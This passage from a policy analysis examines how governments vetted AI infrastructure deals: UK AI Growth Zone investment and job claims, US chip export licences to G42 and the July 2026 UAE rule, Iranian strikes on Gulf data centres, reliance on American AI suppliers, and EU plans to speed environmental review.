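By April 2026, it seems, the government's total no longer included the £20 billion. The reply about Stargate UK gives £28 billion as the potential investment in all five zones, less than the government had announced for the North East alone. Subtracting Blackstone's £10 billion and the £8.2 billion announced for Lanarkshire in Scotland leaves less than £10 billion for everything else.

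The £100 billion figure is just as unclear. According to the law firm CMS, DSIT's November 2025 policy paper expected its measures for growth zones to unlock up to £100 billion. Four months later, Narayan used the same figure for pledges to the whole British AI sector. These may be separate sums that happen to match, and a list of the pledges behind each would show whether they are.

Campaigners have had more success tracing the job figures. Foxglove (2026), a legal campaign group, worked with the *Financial Times* on an analysis disputing the government's claims. Foxglove and Action to Protect Rural Scotland used freedom of information requests to obtain DSIT's account of where several of the numbers came from, which EuropeanPowell sets out. The figure for North Wales comes from a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament.

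| Zone | Jobs announced | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| North East England | More than 5,000 | The data centres' developer |
| South Wales | The North East figure, reused | The same developer |
| Lanarkshire | 3,400 | The North East figure, scaled down |
| North Wales | 3,450 | Oxford Economics, which the government commissioned |

The developer's estimate needed a second opinion because the developer wanted the zone, although in 2025 a developer would have known more about staffing than DSIT did. The government sought a second opinion only for North Wales. Scaling the number down for Lanarkshire also assumed that a different project in a different place would create jobs in the same proportion.

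Of the more than 5,000 jobs announced for the North East, a DSIT minister said 1,600 would be direct, and 1,200 of those would be in construction. That leaves 400 permanent jobs at ten data centres. Much of the total was not new, because the government had already promised more than 4,000 jobs there in September 2024, a year before the zone existed. The North East Combined Authority's version of the announcement, *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*, was more careful, saying the investment "could create up to 5,000 jobs in the long term" where DSIT had written "more than 5,000".

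### Lanarkshire

The Lanarkshire zone, announced in January 2026, is the hardest case to judge because part of it is clearly going ahead. CoreWeave and DataVita, a Scottish data centre company, were to build an £8.2 billion complex by 2030, powered by renewables generated on site. In July the *Guardian* reported that the development had misrepresented its power plans, according to Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026). AInauten, a site that summarises AI news, says the government and DataVita now accept that the complex will connect to the grid. Internal papers had described the power supply as unresolved while public statements promised renewables, according to a second AInauten summary.

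If that is right, officials knew about the weakness, as they did at Solyndra. The change also moves costs from the developer to the public, because a data centre that connects to the grid instead of making its own electricity takes capacity that another user in the queue could have had, and may claim the Scottish power discount.

DataVita defends itself by saying that it is already building. In August the National Wealth Fund guaranteed £202 million of a £300 million loan package that will pay to expand the company's existing data centre and build a second. In the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026), DataVita's managing director, Danny Quinn, contrasts the scheme with the "plenty of talk" about AI infrastructure, saying that work is well advanced and "every megawatt is contracted".

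Quinn's claim is better supported than those made about Loughton or Cobalt Park, because five lenders have agreed to finance the work. But the £300 million is less than 4% of the £8.2 billion. The zone is supposed to reach at least 500 MW, while Barbour ABI, which tracks construction projects, lists DataVita's existing site at 24 MW with plans for 40 MW. The company also has detailed approval for a £320 million data centre next door. The government announced the loans alongside the same 3,400 jobs, and a Scottish minister welcomed private investment of more than £8 billion, so a reader could easily take the small, well-documented project as proof of the large one.

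The guarantee also gives banks less reason to check the borrower, because they would lose less money if it failed. The state has taken on up to two-thirds of the loan, so the quality of the National Wealth Fund's own due diligence matters more than the presence of well-known lenders. The fund says that its guarantee gives lenders "the confidence to invest" where private finance is hard to secure. That is the guarantee's purpose, but it also implies that the lenders wanted protection.

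### Does it matter if the money is private?

Narayan generally answered questions about withdrawals with the position the UK government stated in April, that "decisions on investment are a matter for private companies". There is a good case for this. If Nscale never builds at Loughton, its shareholders and lenders bear the cost, and there is no grant to recover. Companies often change their plans, and an official who demanded bank statements before welcoming an investor might lose a good one. Investors also have more expertise than DSIT in judging data centres, and Microsoft eventually acted on the lack of power at Loughton.

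The argument covers only the company's money. The state also commits grid capacity, protected land, planners' time, cheaper electricity, business rates and, in Lanarkshire, a guarantee. The discounts cost nothing if the project never goes ahead, but the reserved grid capacity will have kept out other users, whose losses nobody records.

The credibility lost through inflated promises is harder to put a figure on. Councils, universities and colleges plan courses around the jobs that ministers announce, and residents weigh a promised 5,000 jobs against noise and pylons. Inflated promises also hurt sound developers, who have to persuade a more sceptical public. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reports that Nebius, a cloud company, has agreed to install AI equipment at a data centre campus in Newport, the first announced customer commitment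 in the South Wales zone. The North East announcement lacked this kind of evidence.

A government can match its checks to the support it is giving, since a full audit of every pledge would be excessive. If ministers only attend a launch, they can describe the promised investment as the company's own estimate. Once they reserve power or land, they need proof that the company has a grid connection date, control of the site and a customer. Each of the British cases depended on whether the company had a particular document, which a competent official could have asked for within a week, without months of forensic accounting.

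### Contracts without competition

Direct awards raise a different problem because the public pays the company. The best-known recent example in AI is the contract worth about £240 million that the Ministry of Defence awarded to the American software company Palantir without competition in December 2025.

That contract, like many of the awards that critics cite, pays for data analysis software, not a data centre. The totals in circulation come from a campaign group and depend on what it counts as AI. A chatbot licence, a renewal of existing software and a large computing contract each count as one award. A direct award can be sensible when a department already uses a supplier's system and switching would cost more than a competition would save, although this is also how a supplier becomes impossible to replace. The counts are therefore weak evidence that governments rushed the purchase of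 AI infrastructure, but they are a reason to look at individual contracts.

Direct awards leave more of a record than investment pledges. Under the Procurement Act 2023, a public body generally has to publish a notice explaining why it is making a direct award before it does so, and publish details of the contract afterwards. There are exceptions for national security. A rival can read the notice and challenge the award in court. Nobody has to publish anything comparable when a minister announces that a company will spend £2 billion of its own money.

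### What Canada and South Korea disclose

Canada's support for Cohere, a Toronto company that develops AI models, shows how a deal can be more transparent when a government puts in its own money. In December 2024 the federal government committed up to C$240 million so that Cohere could buy computing power from a new Canadian data centre, which CoreWeave was to operate. The public knew the recipient, the purpose and the most that the state would pay. Canadian law also requires federal departments to publish their larger grants and contributions every quarter, with the amount, the dates and a description.

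Canada's quarterly disclosures do not normally include the payment milestones, the conditions for clawback or the contract between the recipient and its supplier, so an outsider cannot tell whether Canada would recover its money if the data centre were late. They also do not show whether Ottawa was right to pick Cohere. But a newspaper can compare the C$240 million with what Cohere receives, which it cannot do with a pledge.

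South Korea's public tender for a national computing centre drew no bids on its original terms, which embarrassed the government. But before officials had a partner to defend, they learned that the project did not attract investors. Britain learned of the problems at Loughton and Cobalt Park after the ceremonies.

### The records that would settle the question

One missing record is DSIT's file on each announcement, which would show what officials asked, whom they asked, what they learned, and when. If the Loughton file contains a letter warning that the site would not get a power connection until the 2030s, officials ignored the result of a check, and more due diligence would not have helped. If it contains no question about power, they skipped the check, and if they asked only after the announcement, they postponed it. Only skipping or postponing the check would be evidence that the government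 gave up due diligence for speed.

The other is an annual account of each pledge, showing the money spent so far, how much went on buildings and how much on chips, whether the space is new or rented, the power connected, and the number of permanent staff. It would also need a baseline, because the zones included projects already under way. Data Centre Review reports that Search Acumen, a property data company, used freedom of information requests to count planning permissions and found that North Tyneside granted ten relevant ones in 2025, up from four in 2024. Many of those projects were already in the planning system before the zone existed, so the rise can't be credited to the zone without knowing what would have happened anyway.

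Nscale has had to disclose a good deal about its customer contracts and financing terms to sell shares in New York, and American investors can now read more about its finances than DSIT has ever told Parliament. Companies will object that such details are confidential. For those that are not listing, the National Audit Office has a legal right to see DSIT's papers and could report whether the evidence existed without publishing the prices.

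## Were partners and sites vetted for security?

Britain's dealings with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, are the best-known case of security vetting that came too late. In 2003 BT, the former state telephone company, told officials that Huawei was interested in a large contract to modernise BT's network. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee found in 2013 that officials did not tell ministers until 2006, a year after BT had signed. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury where engineers looked for flaws in its products under the supervision of British intelligence officials. In 2019 the centre's oversight board wrote that it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks.

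In January 2020 Boris Johnson's government approved Huawei for 5G networks, with conditions. Operators had to keep its equipment out of the network's core and could use it for no more than 35% of the outer part that connects phones to masts. In May the United States required chipmakers worldwide to get a licence before using American technology to make Huawei's chips. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that Huawei would have to switch to components that nobody could vouch for, and in July the government reversed its decision. Operators could buy no new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and had to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told MPs that the January and July decisions together would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

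Congress also underestimated the cost of removal. In 2020 it provided $1.9 billion for a new programme that would pay mostly small, rural operators to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese firm. Eligible costs came to nearly $5 billion, and Congress did not cover the gap until December 2024.

Britain had vetted Huawei, and its officials probably knew more about the company's products than officials in any other country that bought them, but they learned it after the operators had come to depend on the equipment. An American decision about exports caused the reversal in July, when Huawei had done nothing new. The British approval had not allowed for such a decision, although the United States had already restricted sales to Huawei in 2019. A government backing AI infrastructure can likewise check a partner too late, or overlook how much the partner depends on another government's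 decisions.

### G42 and the deals of May 2025

The selling country does most of the vetting for advanced AI chips. The United States has required licences for sales to the Gulf since 2023, mainly because officials feared that China would get the chips or be able to use them. They worried most about G42, an Abu Dhabi company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

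In 2024 a House of Representatives committee found that G42 had "extensive ties" to Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research, according to Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024). G42 promised to remove Huawei's hardware from its systems and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Bloomberg then reported that a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon had taken over those stakes. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security For Sale*, a partisan staff report, repeats a more serious allegation from the *Financial Times* that American intelligence officials caught G42 supplying technology that China used to improve its missiles. The intelligence is secret, so outsiders cannot judge it.

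The Biden administration dealt with these worries by licensing chips to Microsoft rather than to G42. Sources told Axios that the licence, granted in September 2024, required Microsoft to keep out anyone physically in China, anyone working for the Chinese government or a company based there, and anyone under US Treasury sanctions. It also barred anyone from using the site to train models for people from countries under an American arms embargo.

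The numbers being discussed when President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025 were far larger. G42 would get a fifth of the planned 500,000 chips a year, and American companies would get the rest. Over the life of the deal, G42 could buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025).

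The same week Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, set out how outsiders could tell a good deal from a bad one. They thought tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk. More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Emirati or Saudi companies on course for data centres big enough to train the most advanced models, and a million for a single company could make the world's largest training site. They wanted deals to include these protections:

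- The buyer cuts its financial ties to China and other American adversaries and removes their technology.
- Large sites meet US government cybersecurity standards.
- Chinese customers cannot use the chips remotely to train advanced models, or for military or intelligence work.
- The buyer needs American permission to pass chips on.
- The buyer regularly reports where the chips are and how it protects them.

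In their view, the main way to enforce such terms was the threat to refuse the next licence, since chips soon need replacing.

The Emirati government made a similar promise. Its ambassador in Washington described a "Regulated Technology Environment" in which approved companies would follow extensive physical and cybersecurity rules and undergo regular audits (Al Otaiba, in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*).

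### The November 2025 licences

American officials postponed much of the vetting until after the announcement. In October 2025 the Commerce Department licensed the first chips for the UAE under the new deal, but only for American companies such as Oracle, while G42 was still waiting, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. On 19 November the department approved sales to G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company. Each could buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or the equivalent.

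G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had talked of 600,000 over three years. At Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's conversion rate for the previous generation of the chip, 35,000 chips equal roughly 90,000 H100s, far below the level that worried them. They would fill a data centre of about 100 MW, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis in Just Security, an American journal of law and security policy.

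The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It added that officials were "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which could mean that they were explaining settled terms or still negotiating them. The department has not published the terms. In January 2026 Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called the approvals a model for other countries but asked the department to publish the requirements, so that companies would know what to build and all partners would meet the same standard.

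The delay had some effect on G42. The company built monitoring to American specifications into its own sites in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Its secure environment follows a US government catalogue of cybersecurity controls (Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*). After a meeting in March, the State Department said this environment was already working and promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance" (Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026)).

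The State Department said that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" a shared system for tracking the chips, but the UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships* describes the system as letting American partners monitor them continuously. G42 may have finished the system between the two statements, but no independent inspector has reported on it.

Only a first batch of chips had reached G42 by early July, so the Commerce Department had little time to see whether the company kept to its terms before dropping the licence requirement.

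### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE into the group of countries that gets the easiest terms for American exports, alongside long-standing allies. Press reports described chips and military goods as licence-free for the UAE, but the change is narrower than that, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2026) explains in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*. The text is in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). A company still needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list:

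- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies or contractors.
- G42 and its cloud business Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The list includes the companies most likely to buy chips for the Abu Dhabi campus, so the remaining licence requirement mostly affects firms outside the deal. BIS also said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati technology investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon controls.

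Other companies can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Disputed licence applications can take 90 days. The Defence and Energy departments normally help to review licence applications, but neither has a named role in decisions about the list. BIS did not ask for public comment, which is normal for export rules because Congress exempted them from that step.

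The change removed the licence requirement for approved buyers, so officials no longer had a licence to attach security terms to. Under a general provision of the US export regulations, licence conditions no longer bind buyers once the goods stop needing a licence, so the change probably also lifted the conditions on chips that had already arrived.

| Safeguard | Before July 2026 | For approved buyers since |
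|---|---|---|
| Remote use from China | Microsoft's 2024 licence barred access and model training | No licence to hold such a ban; general controls on military and other dangerous uses remain |
| Reporting | G42's 2025 licence required it, on unpublished terms | Depends on G42's own monitoring and on agreements between the governments |
| Protection of model files | Officials could demand it as a licence condition | Depends on the companies and their contracts |
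| Number of chips | Up to 35,000 for G42 under its 2025 licence | No limit |
| Transfer within the UAE | Needed American permission | Needs a licence unless the new holder is also on the list |

The biggest loss is probably control over remote use. Export rules mainly control where a chip goes and who takes possession of it. A Chinese company that rents computing time in Abu Dhabi never takes possession of the chips, so Washington had relied on licence terms to limit such customers. The Just Security analysis concludes that those limits no longer apply. It also warns that American officials now have less oversight of the sites and less legal authority to protect the files of advanced models that companies run there.

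The United States has kept some power over the buyers. Companies must still obey the general bans on sales to dangerous users. Microsoft's private agreement with G42, which includes a compliance committee and penalties, does not depend on the licence. BIS can also take a company off the list, and G42 and Core42 must apply again if they have not become American companies by 6 April 2027. In September Bloomberg reported that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American firms, according to The Next Web.

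The expiry date works a little like a milestone, except that G42 gets the chips first. For almost nine months, it can buy as many chips as suppliers will sell it, and it keeps them even if it misses the deadline. G42 still has a reason to comply, because supply will limit how many chips it gets and it will want more after April. But the Commerce Department could have withheld the licence until G42 had changed its ownership.

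Under the rule, companies on the list will also have to notify CFIUS, the American investment screening committee, of fewer of their investments in US businesses, according to lawyers at Skadden (Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*).

### Reasons and suspicions

The administration presents the rule mainly as a reward for an ally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. It adds that the UAE has reaffirmed its promise to match its domestic AI spending with investment in American AI infrastructure. In the rule itself, BIS also praises the UAE's export controls and notes that the bureau keeps an export control officer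 there to watch for smuggling.

These are reasonable arguments for trusting the Emirati government more, but they are less convincing about G42, because a country's help in a war is not evidence about a company's customers. BIS could have cited G42's monitoring system or its record under the November licence, but cited neither in its published explanation.

Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues that the UAE's new export status will strengthen AI security and has called some commentary on it inaccurate (Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His company gains from the rule, but there is a case for his view. If American companies run most of the sites, Washington can apply American law to them wherever the chips are, and a friendly UAE has less reason to buy from Huawei.

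Critics say the United States gave up its leverage for very little. The Just Security analysis finds no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. It predicts that Saudi Arabia, Israel and others will ask for the same treatment. Saudi Arabia did not receive that treatment in July, so Humain still needs licences and officials can set terms for its chips.

The financial ties make the administration's judgement harder to trust. The *Wall Street Journal* reported, according to a summary by Senate Banking Democrats, that an investment firm backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million four days before the January 2025 inauguration. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million at the start, and the family of Steve Witkoff, now the president's Middle East envoy,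 at least $31 million. G42's chief executive and general counsel joined the cryptocurrency company's board. MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance.

Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule and wants Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). President Trump has said that his family handles the business and that he did not know about the investment. The *New York Times* investigated the chip and cryptocurrency deals in September 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in return for the other.

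The pace of the licences also suggests that the investment did not buy access outright. If it had, G42 probably wouldn't have waited ten months after the inauguration for about a third of the chips it wanted in a year. Officials at Commerce and State apparently resisted. But the July rule meant those officials no longer decided whether the approved buyers got chips, and the president's family had a financial link to the owner of one of those buyers. Even if the decision was sound, outsiders can't tell whether the conflict of interest influenced it unless the administration publishes the security assessment behind it.

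### A campus beside an air base

Checks on diversion ask where the chips might go. They do not ask what might hit the building.

In March 2026, Iran's retaliatory attacks on Gulf states that host American forces damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July. The Amazon sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

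In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map of its supposed location. Stargate UAE is the 1 GW first phase of the 5 GW campus. G42 is building it for OpenAI with Oracle and others at a cost of $30 billion. Two people told Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi, which hosts American troops and has come under attack in the war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

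Six people told Reuters that the UAE was changing the plan, and four of them said a network of data centres across the country would probably replace the single 10-square-mile campus. The first phase would go ahead with extra protection. Officials were considering underground halls, sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, missile and drone interceptors, blast-resistant concrete, and spare power and cooling. All six spoke anonymously, and Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to completion or what it would cost. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details.

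This kind of attack was foreseeable in May 2025, though the exact war was not. In 2019 drones and missiles hit the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq and briefly halved the country's output, and American and Saudi officials blamed Iran. In January 2022 the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that Iran arms, attacked Abu Dhabi and killed three people. A week later American troops at Al Dhafra took shelter while their air defences shot down two more missiles. Microsoft reported that Russia had fired a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data centre early in its 2022 invasion. Then in June 2025, less than six weeks after the campus announcement, Iran fired missiles at the American base at Al Udeid in Qatar.

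There are arguments in defence of officials who missed the risk of an attack. Al Dhafra's air defences may have made the land nearby look safer. The UAE had gone decades with very few attacks, and investors in its airports, towers and oil plants had accepted the same risk. Specialists who were sceptical of the deals did not stress it either. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's May 2025 list of protections covers theft, diversion and misuse, but not an attack on the site. If careful critics overlooked the danger, it is harsh to blame officials alone.

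Still, anyone choosing the site could easily have asked whether 5 GW of computers should stand beside an air base that had come under missile attack three years earlier. Spreading the sites out would have cost far less in 2025, when the campus was only a plan, than it will once builders have laid cables and foundations. Emirati officials may have considered the risk and accepted it, but Reuters' sources said that the review began only after Iran started firing.

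The new design also makes the sites harder to vet. Guards and inspectors can watch one campus more easily than a dozen smaller halls, some of them underground. US officials checking that every chip is where G42 reports it to be will have more places to visit, and they have just lost the licence terms that required G42 to make those reports.

### What buyers check about American suppliers

Middle powers have spent more effort on keeping Chinese suppliers out than on assessing how far they can depend on American ones. Their main legal tool is foreign investment screening, which suits takeovers better than new buildings. Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, an investor must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company in one of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI and data infrastructure. An American firm that builds a data centre or rents a hall in one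 does not acquire such a company. Ministers can examine a purchase of land, but the investor does not have to tell them about it.

France goes further with its SecNumCloud certificate, which the state expects for sensitive government data in commercial clouds. The certificate limits any one non-European shareholder to 24% and all of them together to 39%. Orange and Capgemini set up a company called Bleu to offer Microsoft's services on these terms, and Thales did the same with Google's technology through S3NS. A foreign court would find it harder to demand data from such a company. But Bleu and S3NS still need software updates from the United States, so the certificate gives less protection against interruptions to the service than against foreign demands for data.

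Buyers had some warning in 2025 that a service might stop. In May the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to a Microsoft email account after the US government imposed sanctions. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court. In June a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that the company could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement.

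In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic announced the order in a post that LBC (2026) reproduced. The export control directive cited national security and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

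Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer, including Americans, to be sure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls based on users' nationality. The order was in effect from 12 June to 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

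The government had a serious concern, as experts feared that Mythos-class models could speed up cyberattacks on banks and other old, complicated systems. Anthropic replied that it had worked with the government on safety before the launch and that rival models could find minor software flaws too. Whoever was right, foreign customers had no part in the dispute and no time to prepare for the ban. It covered only two models and lasted eighteen days, so most users could switch to an older one. But a government that had built a hospital or benefits system around a single model could not have counted on being able to switch.

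Owning the data centre would not have helped, because the order applied to users by nationality, wherever they were. A British agency would have lost access to the model whether it used servers in Newport or Virginia. That weakens one of the main arguments for hurrying to build at home. Domestic computing power helps a country keep running models whose files it already holds, such as open-weight models that anyone can download. For a model that an American company serves under licence, the country needs a second supplier and a tested plan for switching.

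Few governments routinely check how exposed a service is to foreign control. The European Commission wants to introduce such checks, called sovereignty risk assessments, in its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would also speed up permits. Ordinary cybersecurity checks largely ignore this risk, although an order from the US government can shut down even a cloud service with excellent encryption.

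The Commission has tried this kind of method in its own purchasing. In a €180 million cloud tender launched in October 2025, it graded bidders on eight subjects, including ownership, exposure to foreign law, supply chain and the ability to keep operating without outside support. The scale ran from no sovereignty to full European control, and the Commission set minimum grades. Grades are more useful than a yes-or-no label because a buyer can set a lower minimum for a library catalogue than for a police database.

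Agreeing on the grades is difficult. An earlier EU plan for a common cloud security certificate stalled because some member states wanted to exclude providers subject to foreign law, while others feared losing American services. A 2024 draft dropped the ownership requirements. The new assessments could run into the same dispute, or become a formality that officials complete after choosing a supplier. They will also have limited effect if every bidder relies on Nvidia's chips, because the American government can block their export. Strict grades also raise prices, since fewer companies can bid.

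A sovereignty assessment takes time, but a short version need not delay a deal. Before signing, officials can ask which foreign government could order the supplier to stop, how much notice the contract guarantees, and which tasks could move to another supplier within a week. British operators' position in 2020 would have looked different if someone had asked these questions about Huawei's chips.

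### What would settle the question

The public record does not show whether the vetting of G42 and Humain was good enough. The licence conditions of November 2025 and the companies' compliance reports would show what officials demanded and received. Much of that material could go to congressional committees, which Democrats will control from January 2027, without being declassified. The interdepartmental file on the July rule matters at least as much. If intelligence and defence officials assessed G42 and supported the change, the critics' case is weaker. If nobody consulted them, a check was skipped, and if they objected, its result was ignored.

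Inspectors could test the claims about diversion by comparing the serial numbers of the chips Nvidia shipped with those in the racks, and by checking G42's customer logs for Chinese companies renting time through intermediaries. Finding one batch of the UAE's chips in a Chinese laboratory would be strong evidence of failure, but finding none would prove much less, because smugglers hide what they do and remote use doesn't require moving any chips.

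Any risk study that the UAE or its American partners made before choosing the campus site would help show how the site was vetted. Insurers and lenders may have written one even if the two governments did not. A study that considered missiles and accepted the risk would be easier to defend than one that covered only flooding and power cuts.

Two leading AI models were unavailable for eighteen days in June 2026. Any ministry that buys American AI services can find out which of its services failed, how long staff took to switch, and whether anyone had known in advance that those services depended on the models.

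## Are environmental review and public consultation skipped or shortened?

Governments have said little about how they check a partner's finances or ownership, but they advertise their plans to speed up environmental review. The new European rules mostly keep the review but shorten it, overlap its stages or move it to before any developer arrives. Projects that get no review at all are usually ones that officials have put in a class that does not need it, often under rules older than the AI boom.

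### Shorter assessments in the EU

EU law lists projects that always need an environmental impact assessment, including motorways and power stations with a heat output of at least 300 MW. For projects on a separate screening list, each member state decides which ones need an assessment, case by case or by setting thresholds.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on speeding-up environmental assessments* (December 2025) covers every industry. Its preamble puts data centres and AI gigafactories (the largest computing sites that the EU plans to support) on the screening list, so states may decide not to require an assessment for them. Data centres were not on the list of projects that must be assessed before, so this is not a new exemption, and the Commission writes that the regulation should not alter the criteria for requiring an assessment.

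In Germany a large data centre can already avoid an environmental assessment. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Faster approval procedures for data centres?* explains that German law does not require an assessment of the data centre itself, only of large emergency generators. Authorities screen generators with a thermal output of 50 MW or more and must fully assess those of 200 MW or more. Diesel generators turn roughly 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity, so the upper threshold corresponds to about 80 MW of backup power. A site that trains AI models can often tolerate an interruption, so it may install little backup and could escape an assessment that a much smaller cloud data centre has to undergo. If the Commission's preamble is kept, German campaigners could argue that authorities must at least screen the building too.

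The proposal's main effect would be on timing. Authorities would have these limits:

| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether the project needs an assessment | 60 days |
| Giving an opinion on what the study must cover | 30 days |
| Consulting the public | 30 to 90 days |
| Confirming that the information is complete | 30 days |
| Reaching a conclusion | 90 days |

The limits add up to 300 days at most, and authorities could extend them by up to 30 days in exceptional cases. The months a developer spends writing its study do not count toward this total. Current EU law gives authorities 90 days for screening and guarantees the public at least 30 days to comment, with no maximum comment period. The Balanced Economy Project objects to the 90-day cap on consultation, but the cap is three times the current minimum.

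Less prominent parts of the text give objectors more reason for concern. An extension to an existing project would need an assessment only if it involved major works with environmental risks similar to or greater than those of the original project. Data centres often grow in stages. A site that expanded four times, each time by 40% of its original size, would end up 2.6 times as large, although no single expansion clearly met the test.

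States could also bar people from raising arguments in court that they had not raised while officials were considering the project, as long as the authority had released the relevant information in time. The EU's Court of Justice struck down a German rule of this kind in 2015. Developers reasonably complain about opponents who save their best argument for a judge. But residents without a lawyer may miss a legal flaw during a 30-day consultation, and such a rule could stop them from raising it later.

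The Commission would require states to employ enough qualified people to meet the deadlines but offers no new money for them. It also made no formal impact assessment of the proposal, citing urgency. The month before, the European Ombudsman had found maladministration in how the Commission prepared several other urgent proposals.

### How a developer would pass through an acceleration zone

The zones come from a separate proposal, the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), published in June. A project would go through these steps:

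1. Within six months of the law taking effect, every member state where companies are building data centres designates at least one zone. Officials consider the grid, network links, uses for waste heat, how large the buildings may be, and whether the land has been built on before.
2. The state analyses the zone's energy needs, and grid operators take the results into account in their plans. It repeats the analysis at least every three years.
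3. The state carries out the environmental assessments and planning procedures that apply to the zone as a whole. Only then can it issue an "aggregated baseline permit", which covers the permissions that data centres there commonly need.
4. A developer goes to a single information point, which helps it apply for whatever the baseline permit leaves out.
5. Once the developer has filed a complete application, the authorities have 12 months to decide.

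Outside the zones, projects that the Commission designates as strategic would get a decision within 18 months, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

SOMO's claim that the zones would bypass environmental assessment is therefore too strong, because the state has to assess the zone before it issues the baseline permit. The order of events is more open to criticism, since designation has a six-month deadline and the baseline permit has none. Under the Commission's proposal on assessments, authorities could take seven months after consultations ended to conclude the assessment of a plan. Most states would probably have to designate and advertise a zone before they had finished assessing it, although the Commission presents the assessment as advance work.

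It is also unclear how much the baseline permit would cover. The article excludes "installation-specific permits", while the preamble excludes only grid connections. If generators and cooling systems count as specific to an installation, officials will still examine the parts of a data centre that cause most of the noise, fumes and water use. If not, the state will approve this equipment before it knows how much of it a developer wants. The article sets no expiry date for baseline permits.

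Every data centre in a zone would count as strategic under the regulation on assessments, which brings the extra privileges listed in the European Commission's *Toolbox for strategic sectors or categories* (2025). Authorities could treat the project as of overriding public interest, a ground on which EU nature law allows damage to protected sites if the project also meets the law's other conditions. If an authority missed the deadline for an intermediate step, that step would count as approved, unless the project needs an environmental assessment. The final decision would always have to be explicit. Courts would hear disputes on their fastest track, where they have one.

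The toolbox is meant for projects that help with resilience and with either decarbonisation or resource efficiency. The Commission declares in advance that data centres in the zones contribute to climate goals, so a gas-powered site would apparently qualify on the same terms as a wind-powered one. Pascoe Sabido of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory made a similar complaint about the wider package, telling Euronews (2026) that industry lobbyists had turned measures for renewables into a fast track for polluting infrastructure. *Reckless Risk-taking*, an analysis by the environmental law charity ClientEarth, warns of "avoidable, yet irreversible, environmental harm" from the proposals on permits and assessments.

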